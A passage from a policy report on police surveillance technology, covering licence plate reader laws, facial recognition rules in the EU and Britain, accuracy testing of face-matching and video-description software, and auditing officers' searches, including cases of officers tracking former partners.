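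Virginia's statute now bars police from sharing license plate data with any database belonging to another state, a federal agency or a company. Police forces within the state may still search each other's records, and police may also share data in response to a court order or a subpoena issued by a court. The chairman of Fairfax County's board told a resident that federal agencies had to go through a legal process that included a search warrant. The statute requires less, because a court can issue a subpoena without finding probable cause.

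The law that restricted sharing also exempted plate data and search logs from Virginia's public records act. Reporters had discovered the 6.9 million searches by requesting those logs, and they can no longer use the act to get them. Agencies must still report which other agencies have access, but each one compiles its own report.

### How Vermont's police worked around the law

In 2013 Vermont passed one of the country's strictest plate reader laws, which it has amended several times. Under the Vermont Statutes' *Automated license plate recognition systems*, officers can search their own department's records for only seven days. After that they must write to an analyst at a state intelligence centre and give specific facts showing that the data matter to an investigation. After six months they generally need court approval, and after 18 months the state must delete the data. Legislators receive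 a yearly report.

By 2018 the Vermont State Police and 17 other agencies had stopped using license plate readers. A state police captain blamed the rules and the cost of replacing equipment, according to Seven Days' *Many Police Agencies in Vermont Stop Using License Plate Readers* (2018).

Officers then turned to other states' cameras. VTDigger found just over 100 searches of Flock's network on behalf of Vermont police since 2023, about 30 of them for the state police. Analysts at the New England State Police Information Network, a nonprofit that serves police across the region, ran the searches. In one case, a Massachusetts man allegedly sent sexual messages to a detective in Hartford, Vermont, who was posing online as a 13-year-old girl. The nonprofit put a licence plate on a list that tens of thousands of cameras checked, and the detective followed the car for a month. Police arrested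 the man when he came to Vermont, and he pleaded guilty in federal court. The car belonged to a relative, and VTDigger had no indication that police ever suspected the relative.

Nobody had decided to allow the method that led to the arrest, though few people would object to the arrest itself. Vermont's law did not address cameras in other states because no national network existed when legislators wrote it. The yearly report counts requests to Vermont's own intelligence centre, so it left out searches through the nonprofit. Barbara Rachelson, a legislator who helped write the law, learned of the arrangement from a journalist.

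The Vermont town of Manchester installed five Flock cameras in 2023. State officials told the town manager that this complied with the law, partly because the town did not store the data itself. Outside agencies had included Manchester's data in nationwide searches millions of times before the town changed its settings in March 2026.

Vermont's current plate reader law is due to lapse in 2027, and legislators have a ban ready to replace it. The Vermont Statutes' *Prohibition on use of automated law enforcement* forbids every state and local body to "use" plate reader systems, with two possible starting dates, 2 July 2025 or 1 July 2027. The ban might not close the main gap, because the section does not define "use" and it is unclear whether the word covers an officer who asks a nonprofit in another state to search for a car. Legislators could settle this by applying the rules to anyone who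 obtains plate data for a Vermont investigation, wherever the camera is.

### Open records and private journeys

A Washington State case shows how hard it is to give the public access to surveillance records without exposing the people in them. In April 2025, Jose Rodriguez asked the city of Stanwood for everything its Flock cameras had recorded during one hour in March. Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley asked a court to declare that images on Flock's servers were not public records until police downloaded them. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that such a ruling would let police hide any data by storing it with a company.

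In November 2025 Judge Elizabeth Neidzwski ruled against the cities. 404 Media's *Judge Rules Flock Surveillance Images Are Public Records* reported that she held the images were public records because taxpayers had paid for them and the cities used them for a governmental purpose. She also held that an agency "does not have to possess a record" for the law to apply. Rodriguez still did not get the images, because the cities had let the system delete them after 30 days during the case.

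The ruling prevents a government from using a private contract to keep a public system secret. But a stalker could also request an hour of images from the camera nearest a victim's home, without being a police officer or giving a reason. Virginia instead exempted everything from disclosure, including the search logs, which mostly show what the police did.

A better rule would let only drivers see the images of their own cars, and let the public read the logs with the plate numbers removed. EFF supports at least the first part, along with redacted disclosure. Norfolk has shown that drivers can be given their own images. It gave an activist, Melissa Corrigan, more than 100 photographs of her car from three days in February 2026. A Flock camera takes six to twelve images of each passing car, so 100 photographs may mean only 8 to 17 passes. An official still has to confirm that the person requesting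 the images drives the car.

### Cities that ended their contracts

Many councils have concluded that no set of limits on Flock's cameras is enough, or that the cameras aren't worth the dispute over them. Common Dreams reported that one campaign group had counted 82 terminated Flock contracts between August 2021 and May 2026. According to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), Secure Justice, an Oakland group that opposes surveillance, counted 90 cancellations in August 2026 alone.

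The Institute for Justice (2026) lists 284 local governments that cancelled or declined to renew a plate reader contract between January 2025 and 22 October 2026, excluding those that only paused or changed vendor. The total is slightly too high because the list includes Newburgh, New York, twice. The institute is suing over the cameras. Flock says that it has signed about ten new city contracts for every one not renewed in 2026, and that more than 6,000 communities use its readers. On those figures, roughly one community in twenty has dropped its contract.

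The opposition crosses party lines. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that two Arizona cities, one leaning left and the other right, ended their contracts on the same day in August. Reasons varied. Hutto, Texas, objected that its policy did not bind the partner agencies that could search its data. Plano disabled its cameras after the governor told state agencies to stop funding them, and two Florida cities acted after the state barred the cameras from its roadsides. Richmond's mayor said the tool had become "less useful" now that other local governments had dropped it. If other places reason the same way, each government that drops the tool makes others more likely to do so.

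Cancelling a contract is less final than a ban, because in many places the police chief or sheriff ended the contract alone, and a successor could sign another. Some cities have only changed supplier, and privacy experts told Diaz (2026), in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, that the alternatives are no better. El Paso's council went further, shutting down a system of 150 cameras and barring officials from installing new ones without its approval. That requirement is the main part of an approval ordinance.

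### Live facial recognition in the European Union and Britain

American limits on facial recognition vary from city to city, while the EU's AI Act sets one rule for most of the Union. Since February 2025 it has forbidden police to use live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions, and each country must pass its own law before its police can use any of them. The Act's definition of "live" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the rule by processing the video a few minutes late.

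England and Wales have no statute specifically on police use of AI. Police rely on their general common-law powers, which are limited by human rights, data protection and equality law, a government code on surveillance cameras and national police guidance.

| | EU AI Act | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Forbidden unless national law allows an exception | Allowed under general powers |
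| Whom police may look for | Missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction; people who pose an imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat; suspects in listed serious crimes that carry at least four years in prison | People on a watchlist that the force draws up under its own policy |
| Who approves a use | A judge or independent authority, beforehand; in an emergency police must apply within 24 hours | A senior police officer |
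| Searching stored footage for a face | A judge or other authority must approve most searches within 48 hours, from December 2027 | No outside approval |

The last row of the EU column shows how much of the Act has yet to take effect. The Act treats retrospective facial recognition as a high-risk use, with duties on testing, records and human supervision. The EU postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but the ban on live use stayed in force. Until December 2027, a police force that films a crowd and identifies people the next day is bound mainly by data protection law and national rules. The Act exempts national security. Its ban on live identification covers faces and other bodily traits, so it does not apply to plate readers.

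One case has shaped Britain's rules more than any other. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras scanned his face in Cardiff while he was shopping and again at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found the force's use of the system unlawful, mainly because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges accepted that the intrusion on Bridges himself was proportionate to the benefit, partly because the system almost immediately deleted the faces of people who matched nobody on the watchlist.

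Forces responded by writing more detailed policies, and their use of facial recognition has since grown. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests, about one for every 3,300 faces. The police would have caught some of those people anyway, but would have needed many more officers to find them. Under the EU's rules, a force could not scan a street for people wanted for shoplifting or for missing a court date, because neither offence is on the list.

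The judgment required clear rules on whom police look for and where, but allowed the police to write those rules themselves. A force can therefore widen its watchlist by changing its own policy, without a vote in Parliament. In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition, including which uses should need approval from outside the force.

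## Testing whether the system is accurate enough

South Wales Police lost the *Bridges* case in 2020 partly because it had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. Finding out requires counting the software's mistakes under realistic conditions. A vendor's single accuracy figure is not enough, because software can make two kinds of error, flagging the wrong person or missing the right one, and reducing one usually increases the other.

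### What to measure

A *false match* occurs when software links someone to the wrong record, and a *missed match* when it fails to recognise someone who is in the database. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Error rates mean little unless the tester also states the threshold and the number of photographs in the database, since a larger database contains more lookalikes.

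Testers should also report the rates separately by sex, age and ethnicity, because a good average can hide a poor result for one group. They should test on the agency's own footage. Srbinovska and colleagues point out that video models often do worse on recordings from a different department, camera model or mounting angle.

### Why most alerts can be false

In an invented example, 100,000 people walk past a live facial recognition camera, and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software recognises nine of the 10. It also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other 99,990, or about 100 people. Officers receive about 109 alerts, and about 100 of them (92%) point to the wrong person.

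In general, if *N* people pass and *W* of them are wanted, and the software recognises a share *r* of the wanted and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

share of alerts that are false = f(N − W) / [f(N − W) + rW]

If 1,000 of the 100,000 were wanted, the same software would produce about 900 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so only about 10% of its alerts would be false. How much an officer can trust an alert therefore depends on how rare wanted people are in that street, which laboratory tests cannot measure in advance.

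The error rate in the example is plausible. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests keeping false alerts below 1 in 1,000 in most live deployments. Real systems do much better at strict settings. London's Metropolitan Police reported that 10 of its 2,077 alerts were false in the year it scanned more than three million faces, though eight of the ten involved Black people. A false alert can still delay and humiliate someone. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime whom the force's cameras wrongly identified, says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

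### Testing live facial recognition

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows how to run a realistic test. In 2022, 401 volunteers, including film extras and police cadets, each walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times. The laboratory, which is Britain's measurement institute, later ran the video through Corsight's software twice. In one run, the watchlist included the volunteers' photographs, which showed how often the software recognised them. In the other, it contained about 180,000 police custody photographs of other people and none of the volunteers, so any alert about a volunteer was false.

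The laboratory then estimated the number of false alerts for a more typical watchlist of 18,000, assuming that a list a tenth as long produces about a tenth as many. The last two columns below apply its results to the invented crowd of 100,000 people, 10 of whom are wanted.

| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alert rate | False alerts in the invented crowd | Share of alerts that are false |
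|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 | 120 | 93% |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 | 53 | 85% |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | 18 | 66% |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 37% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 removes about 115 false alerts and causes the system to miss fewer than one additional person out of the ten wanted. On these figures, a strict setting is a good tradeoff for this software.

The figures are less certain than they appear. The rate of 1 in 5,700 is based on seven false alerts, which involved only three volunteers. The days were sunny, and the laboratory had asked people not to look down at their phones as they approached. Even in these favourable conditions, the share of volunteers whom the software recognised at threshold 55 varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus.

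The differences between groups depended on the threshold. At 50, the average false alert rate of 1 in 1,900 met the College's expectation, but the rate was about 1 in 375 for Black women and zero for white volunteers. The laboratory therefore judged the system inequitable at that setting with a list of 18,000. It judged the system equitable at 55 because the remaining differences were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the software treats groups equally, because a test with only seven false alerts could hardly have detected a difference.

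### Testing searches of stored images

British police make about 25,000 facial recognition searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind those searches, made by the company Cognitec. When the right person was in the test database, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Because a ranking always has somebody at the top, the laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, and counted how often the software returned anyone above the threshold:

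| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

A false match here harms the person whose old custody photograph appears on the list. Police searches may well produce more false matches than the laboratory test did, because the test used sharp photographs and about 180,000 reference images, while police compare faces from street cameras and doorbells with a database about a hundred times larger.

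The police knew of the bias long before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold for matches. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

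The fall to 14% does not show how many of the lost leads were correct. Even with good photographs, the strict setting missed 8% of the people it should have found, so some of them surely were. The chiefs needed to know how many true and false matches each setting produced, which the number of leads does not show.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's tests, the software did that well only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, which suggests that police use a threshold in that range. At those thresholds, at least 2.7% of searches for people not in the database gave a false match.

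### Software that describes what happened

Models that describe video make a wider range of mistakes because they have to recognise actions as well as faces. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* reports a test on 185 hours of public recordings from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia. Thirty-three students labelled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting, for instance, whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone or drew a weapon. The researchers then tested 12 AI models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Qwen.

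*EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI models were right about basic facts in one-minute clips of police body-camera video 77% of the time, and the worst 11%. Even strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to tell when an officer's weapon was out. The paper attributes this to training video that is staged and well lit, whereas body cameras produce blurred and shaky pictures. It did not test the specialised products that police buy, so an agency cannot assume that those do better and should ask for the same test on them. Weapons appear in few recordings, so a model can have a good average score and still miss most of the events that matter. Software that looks for stops that officers failed to report has the same difficulty.

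Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested whether recordings support the events that AI systems report. They collected 27 published body camera recordings from 16 British police forces, totalling 118 minutes. Each system had to list events of 16 types, such as handcuffing or Taser use, with their start and end times, and transcribe what each speaker said. A separate AI model then compared each reported event with the video and sound.

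| System | Reported events that the recording did not support | Speech not credited to the right speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own system | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus (Alibaba) | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni (Nvidia) | 29.5% | 47.6% |

These unsupported events include inventions, but also events that the recording supports only in part or leaves uncertain. To check the AI judge, two people labelled 100 of the events without knowing which system had produced them. The judge's verdict matched their final verdict on 96. The judge wrongly accepted one of the 25 events they had rejected, but with so few cases its true error rate on such events could be nearly one in five.

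Small error rates add up over a whole recording. If the best system lists ten events, each with an 86.4% chance of being supported by the recording, and its errors are independent, the chance that all ten are supported is about 23%. Crediting speech to the wrong speaker can be worse, because one person's threat can be attributed to someone else, and such mistakes can pass into reports that officers draft with AI. All the systems did worst on the three recordings full of shouting or crowd noise, conditions typical of protests and violent arrests.

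The sample is small, most of it comes from news outlets, and the researchers ranked their own system first. The models may also have seen the published footage in training, which would make them look more accurate than they are. Mustafa and Husain conclude that a person should check every output against the footage before anyone relies on it.

### Two failures and the checks that should have stopped them

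On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, a 17-year-old student, was sitting outside his high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. An AI security camera mistook his crisp packet for a gun. According to the principal's letter to families, the school system's security staff reviewed the alert, saw no weapon and cancelled it. The principal did not realise the alert had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local police. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made Allen kneel, handcuffed him and searched him.

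Human reviewers had therefore checked the alert and reached the right answer. The mistakes were sending the alert to people who could call the police before anyone had confirmed it, and cancelling it without making sure those people knew. Sending the alert to the reviewers first, and passing it on only if they saw a gun, would have prevented the confrontation.

Police did a poor job of checking a facial recognition match in the case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. The software linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. A detective in Fargo compared the suspect's picture with her driving licence and social media photographs and concluded that she was the same woman. Police arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after four grandchildren. The Conversation's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) reports that she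 spent five months in jail before her release on 24 December 2025. Her lawyer had obtained bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

The detective's comparison added little because the software had picked Lipps for looking like the suspect, so any honest reviewer would have seen a resemblance. A useful check has to rest on something other than the face, such as the bank records, which were already available before the arrest.

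In Britain, the Home Office says that investigators must always look for other evidence before acting on a facial recognition match. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know this and that others made too few enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some users had also searched with blurred pictures or pictures showing several faces. Any test of accuracy therefore has to include the people who act on the results as well as the software.

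### When to test, and who should do it

An agency should test software before buying it, using recordings that the vendor has never seen and the threshold and watchlist size it intends to use. The sample has to be large, because software that makes no false alerts among *n* people could still have a false alert rate as high as about 3/*n*. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a British government record, lists a three-day operation at the Welsh port of Holyhead in which the cameras saw 2,038 faces and produced no alerts. The false alert rate could still be as high as about 1 in 680, which would fail the College's standard. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the agency needs about 3,000 people with no false alerts, and the same number from each group it wants to check.

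The agency should test again whenever it changes the software, the cameras, the threshold or the length of the watchlist. Between tests, it should publish the same information for every deployment as the Holyhead record contains: the threshold, watchlist size, faces seen, alerts, incorrect alerts and arrests. These figures also show whether the system is useful. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police on London's railways spent £320,000 to scan more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the system. The system wrongly flagged almost no innocent passengers, but the trial gives little reason to pay for it.

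The tester should neither sell the system nor use it. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares vendors' face search software. It sets each product to allow false matches in 0.3% of searches and then counts the correct matches it misses, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* explains. The results help a buyer draw up a shortlist but do not show how a product will perform on a particular force's cameras.

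Independent testers also need the right to publish. The National Physical Laboratory found the bias in the police database, but the Home Office, which had commissioned the work, published it only in December 2025. Ministers had known since October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about it roughly a week before commenting, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In November 2026 the government announced an independent watchdog for police use of such technology (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The watchdog could prevent a similar delay if testers had to send it their results on the day they sent them to the police.

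### What result should end use

The agency, or preferably the body that approves the system, should write down before the test what result would count as a failure. Otherwise the people who want the tool will decide afterwards what is good enough, as the police chiefs did when they restored the lower threshold.

For live facial recognition, a reasonable rule would apply the limit of 1 in 1,000 to every group rather than to the average. With a watchlist of 18,000, the Corsight software would fail at a threshold of 50 and narrowly pass at 55, where the rate for Black women is about 1 in 1,200. If a force makes an arrest based only on a match from a search of stored images, it should suspend those searches until someone outside the unit has reviewed its earlier cases. An agency should stop using software that describes video if it cannot show that a person checked each statement that entered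 a record.

Sometimes no setting is acceptable because the threshold that removes the bias also makes the tool useless to detectives. The force should then stop using the tool until a better one is available. Police will object that some of the lost leads concern rapists and murderers. A legislature could address this by allowing the tool for the most serious crimes, provided that a second officer finds independent evidence before anyone approaches the person it identifies.

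### If the models keep improving

A common reply to these results is that they are out of date. The Princeton team tested models from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. In face matching, Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the company already had version 5.9, and that its newer software had clearly narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups. The Home Office has since bought another company's algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups. Statewatch, a group critical of such surveillance, concedes in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* that objections based on inaccuracy will become less convincing.

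The reply is right that a bad result should not rule out a type of software for ever. However, the Princeton researchers found that models had improved quickly at coding and transcription but not substantially on real body camera video. Forces also benefit from better software only if they install it.

Because these systems improve quickly, a good test result also goes out of date. A new version can make different mistakes, and its scores may follow a different scale, so a threshold of 0.8 that was safe last year may let through many more false matches after an update. The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce each new version and keep the old one running until the new one has passed the tests. The agency also needs to keep some of its own labelled footage for these tests and not share it with the vendor, because the next model may otherwise be trained on the test answers.

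## Auditing who searched and why

Somebody has to examine the audit log to catch an officer who uses a plate reader to follow his former wife. An accuracy test cannot catch him, because the software may read her plate correctly every time.

### What the log should record

The Code of Virginia requires most of the fields below. It does not mention scope, meaning how many agencies' cameras a search covered.

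| Field | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| User | One named officer | Whether the officer worked on the case |
| Date and time | 9 March, 02:14 | Whether the officer was on duty |
| Search terms | A plate, or "white van, roof rack" | Whether the officer keeps looking for the same person |
| Purpose and offence | Burglary | Whether the law allows that purpose |
| Case or call number | 26-01482 | Whether the case exists and involves that car |
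| Scope | Own cameras, or a nationwide search | Whether the search went wider than the case needed |
| Results and copies | 14 sightings, two images downloaded | What police learned, and which copies they must later delete |

The user field is reliable only if officers don't share their logins. A detective in Louisville, Kentucky, shared his with a federal drug agent, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), so the agent's searches would have appeared under the detective's name.

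Some actions that are not searches also need log entries. Adding a plate to a hot list works like a continuous search. In Florida, a deputy put an actress on a watch list and nearly caused a head-on crash as he sped to pull her over. Changes to settings need entries too. In the California city where "statewide lookup" was on without approval, more than 250 agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches, according to the City of Berkeley. When officers search video with AI, the log should include the exact question, the model version and the threshold.

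### Who should hold the log, and how to protect it

A police force needs its search log to supervise officers, but it should not hold the only copy, because its leaders may be the ones misusing the system. In Braselton, Georgia, it was the police chief. The software should immediately send a copy of each entry to an outside inspector. Copies held elsewhere have already proved useful in Virginia, where journalists obtained records of searches by nearly 150 agencies from one county.

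Cryptography can reveal whether anyone has changed the log afterwards. It relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing one letter of the text produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code. The software calculates a code for each entry from that entry and the code before it:

code *k* = H(code *k* − 1, entry *k*)

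The agency publishes the latest code every day. If somebody later deletes entry 500, every code from that point on changes, and the last one no longer matches the published one.

Outsiders can also check a log they are not allowed to read. For each search, the agency publishes a *commitment*, the hash of the log entry together with a long random number. If the hash covered only the entry, an outsider could try every possible plate until a hash matched. The public can count the commitments to learn how many searches there were. An auditor then picks some at random, and the agency must hand over those entries with their random numbers. The auditor recalculates the hashes to confirm that police have not rewritten the entries or replaced them with harmless ones. If the agency hashes its commitments together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, it can prove that an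 entry belongs to a log of 10,000 by disclosing only 14 other hashes.

An agency can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that something is true of hidden entries without revealing them, for example that every case number belongs to an open case. In 2018 the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle and colleagues proposed combining these methods to oversee secret court orders for electronic surveillance.

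A commitment preserves a log entry whether or not it is true. It also cannot reveal a search that the software never logged, so the software has to log each search before it shows any results, and an outsider should test that it does.

### Who does the auditing

In a self-audit, an agency checks its own searches. Virginia requires one at least every 30 days, and the method can catch violations. The Richmond Police Department's *Routine ALPR audit identifies single policy violation* describes a sergeant who broke department policy by giving an FBI agent an image of a car linked to a killing in Washington, D.C.

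Other self-audits have missed obvious warning signs. An officer in Norfolk repeatedly gave "la la la la" as the reason for a search, and nobody noticed until the Institute for Justice sued the city. In Northampton County, Virginia, one deputy made more than 500 searches in four months for "suspicious activity" or a "suspicious vehicle". The sheriff told reporters these entries were too general but said the deputy was investigating drug sales. According to VCIJ at WHRO's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. ‘Why?’ isn’t always clear* (2026), he also said his office audits its searches every month and has never referred a deputy for misuse. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective who had investigated a colleague's misuse of Flock and had allegedly misused it too.

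In a vendor audit, the company that supplies the search system checks its customers' searches. It can see patterns across thousands of agencies, but it has a commercial interest in what it finds. After a Texas sheriff's office ran a nationwide search for a woman who had reportedly had an abortion, Flock Safety reviewed all searches on its system. It reported "not a single credible case" of police using the system to find vulnerable women seeking healthcare, and said the woman's family had feared she was hurt. The Institute for Justice says the deputy searched at the request of her abusive partner. Outsiders cannot tell from the company's summary which account is right.

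In August 2025, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2025), admitted in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that some of the company's public statements about federal agencies had been inaccurate. After a review of the logs, he disclosed pilot projects with Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Homeland Security Investigations.

A state audit is more credible when officials examine the records themselves. In August 2025, an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that CBP had accessed the state's license plate data, which violated Illinois law. By contrast, Virginia's State Crime Commission relies on a questionnaire, and New Jersey's audit relies on the agencies' own reviews.

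An independent auditor neither works for the police nor sells the software. To do the job properly, the auditor must be free to choose the sample, open the case files and publish the results. Journalists and litigants have done part of this work, usually without the case files. VCIJ, a Virginia investigative newsroom, analysed 200,000 searches. The Institute for Justice found that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of Norfolk's 230,000 searches over two years.

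### How to run an audit

1. Check that the log is complete, using the published codes and the vendor's count of searches.
2. Draw a random sample from all searches, including those that outside agencies made on local cameras.
3. Add a targeted sample: one officer repeatedly searching for the same plate, searches outside the officer's shift, vague reasons, nationwide searches, and searches for people who have criticised or complained about the force.
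4. Open the case file behind each search. Did the case exist before the search? Did the officer work on it? Does the file explain why this car mattered?
5. Ask the officer to explain anything the file does not.
6. Apply a sanction where the search was improper, and tell the driver.
7. Publish how many searches the auditors checked, how many were improper, and what happened to the officers.

The fourth step matters most, because an officer can type a lawful reason for an unlawful search. In Menasha, Wisconsin, an officer labelled his searches for a woman he was involved with as "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint. Anyone reading only the log would see ordinary entries. The officer has pleaded not guilty.

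Critics of the police belong in the targeted sample because officers have looked them up. In Waukesha County, Wisconsin, deputies searched more than 100 times for the car of a man who had filed a complaint against one of them. In Akron, Ohio, police tracked an activist and gave "activist recording" as the reason.

Sanctions should depend on the type of breach. An officer who enters "inv" as the reason for a search in a genuine case needs correcting, while one who searches for private reasons should lose access immediately and face discipline and possibly a criminal charge. Prosecutors need a law that covers such misuse. Idaho's attorney general declined to charge a sheriff who had searched for his wife's car several times a day, saying that misusing plate readers was not a "standalone crime" in the state.

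Virginia has such a law, but *Virginia localities rethink use of license plate readers amid privacy concerns* (Cline, 2026) reports that agencies have reported about 20 incidents of unauthorised use and prosecutors have filed only two charges. In November 2026 the Crime Commission unanimously recommended decertifying officers who break the sharing rules, which would end their police careers in the state, and fining agencies $5,000 for each record they share improperly (All Virginia News, *Virginia Crime Commission backs letting police share license plate reader data*, 2026). An agency that improperly shared 200 records would owe $1 million. Because agencies report their own breaches, such large fines could discourage them from looking for them. A lower fine for agencies that come forward would reduce this problem.

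### How many searches to check

Suppose a force makes 10,000 searches and a share *p* of them are improper. If auditors check *n* searches at random, then

chance of finding at least one improper search = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 100 of the 10,000 searches in a log are improper (1%), a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 10 are improper (0.1%), the chance falls to about 26%. To get back to 95%, the auditors would have to check about 2,600 searches, more than a quarter of the log. At ten minutes per case file, that takes about 430 hours instead of 50.

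The formula assumes that auditors recognise every improper search they look at. If they recognise only half, the 95% chance of finding at least one falls to 78%. Very small samples are likely to miss rare misuse. At a New Jersey agency with 99 searches, one of them improper, the required five checks have about a 5% chance of finding it.

Misuse also tends to be concentrated in a few officers, which random sampling does not account for. An officer who looks up a former partner's plate once a week makes 52 improper searches a year. In a log of 100,000 searches, a random sample of 300 has only about a 14% chance of including any of them. A program that lists every plate one officer has searched in more than ten different weeks would find the pattern in seconds.

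Auditors need random samples as well as targeted checks. Officers who learn the rules behind targeted checks can stay just below the limits, and the results do not show how common misuse is. A random sample can estimate that. If three of 300 sampled searches are improper, the best estimate for the whole log is 1%, with a plausible range from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

### Officers who tracked partners

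Marci Bakely of Jefferson, Georgia, could not understand why her former boyfriend, Braselton's police chief, always knew where she had been. In 2024 he texted her that he had looked up her car on Flock once. Months later she checked her plate on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released by local governments, and found that he had searched for her hundreds of times over about 13 months. Including searches for her teenage daughter, the total was roughly 600.

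A judge refused her a restraining order for lack of evidence. The state investigation bureau later arrested the chief, who died before trial. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. In 26 of the cases, the alleged targets were wives, girlfriends, former partners, their new partners, or women the officers wanted to meet.

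The Institute for Justice's database is longer, with 197 incidents that also include mistaken stops and improper sharing. Many entries describe allegations that no court has tested, but some record how the misuse came to light:

| Place | Alleged misuse | Who found it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Habersham County, Georgia | Two deputies tracked people they were in relationships with | The sheriff's office, through internal audits |
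| Greer, South Carolina | A corporal monitored a subordinate he had been involved with | The department, through an internal audit |
| Berkeley, Illinois | An officer misused the system | A driver, by looking up a plate on Have I Been Flocked |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | A deputy searched for his former fiancée thousands of times | The sheriff's office, after a reporter asked |
| Sarasota, Florida | An officer looked up one plate hundreds of times | Investigators, after a reporter asked |
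| Oklahoma City | A sergeant made personal searches over several months | The department, after a member of the public complained |

Removing plate numbers from published logs protects drivers from strangers, but it would also have stopped Bakely from discovering the searches. A state office could solve this by verifying who owns a car and then telling the owner, after a delay to protect open investigations, who searched for it. The office would need logs that go back far enough. Virginia requires police to destroy logs after two years unless they are part of a case, but a dispatcher in Highland Heights, Ohio, allegedly misused Flock for more than two years.

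### Immigration searches and Virginia's statute

VCIJ's *Virginia surveillance network tapped thousands of times for immigration cases* (2025) found nearly 3,000 searches connected with immigration enforcement on Virginia's Flock network over 12 months, mostly before the state's law took effect. In July 2025, police in Berkeley, California, found in their own audit that outside agencies had searched the city's data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP". Audits that look for such terms find only searches whose purpose officers stated openly, so their counts are minimums.

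Alerts can bypass a search log. The Electronic Frontier Foundation found that police in Sparks, Nevada, receive "immigration violation" alerts from ICE's hot list, although their own policy forbids using Flock for immigration enforcement.

Evidence that agencies were breaking Virginia's statute came from two directions. The Crime Commission asked them, and VCIJ's reporters read the logs. The commission's two surveys, published in January and November 2026, produced these results:

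| What agencies admitted | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Having no plate reader policy | 26 | 6 |
| Keeping data for more than 21 days | 33 | 7 |
| Continuously sharing data with agencies in other states | 20 | 4 |

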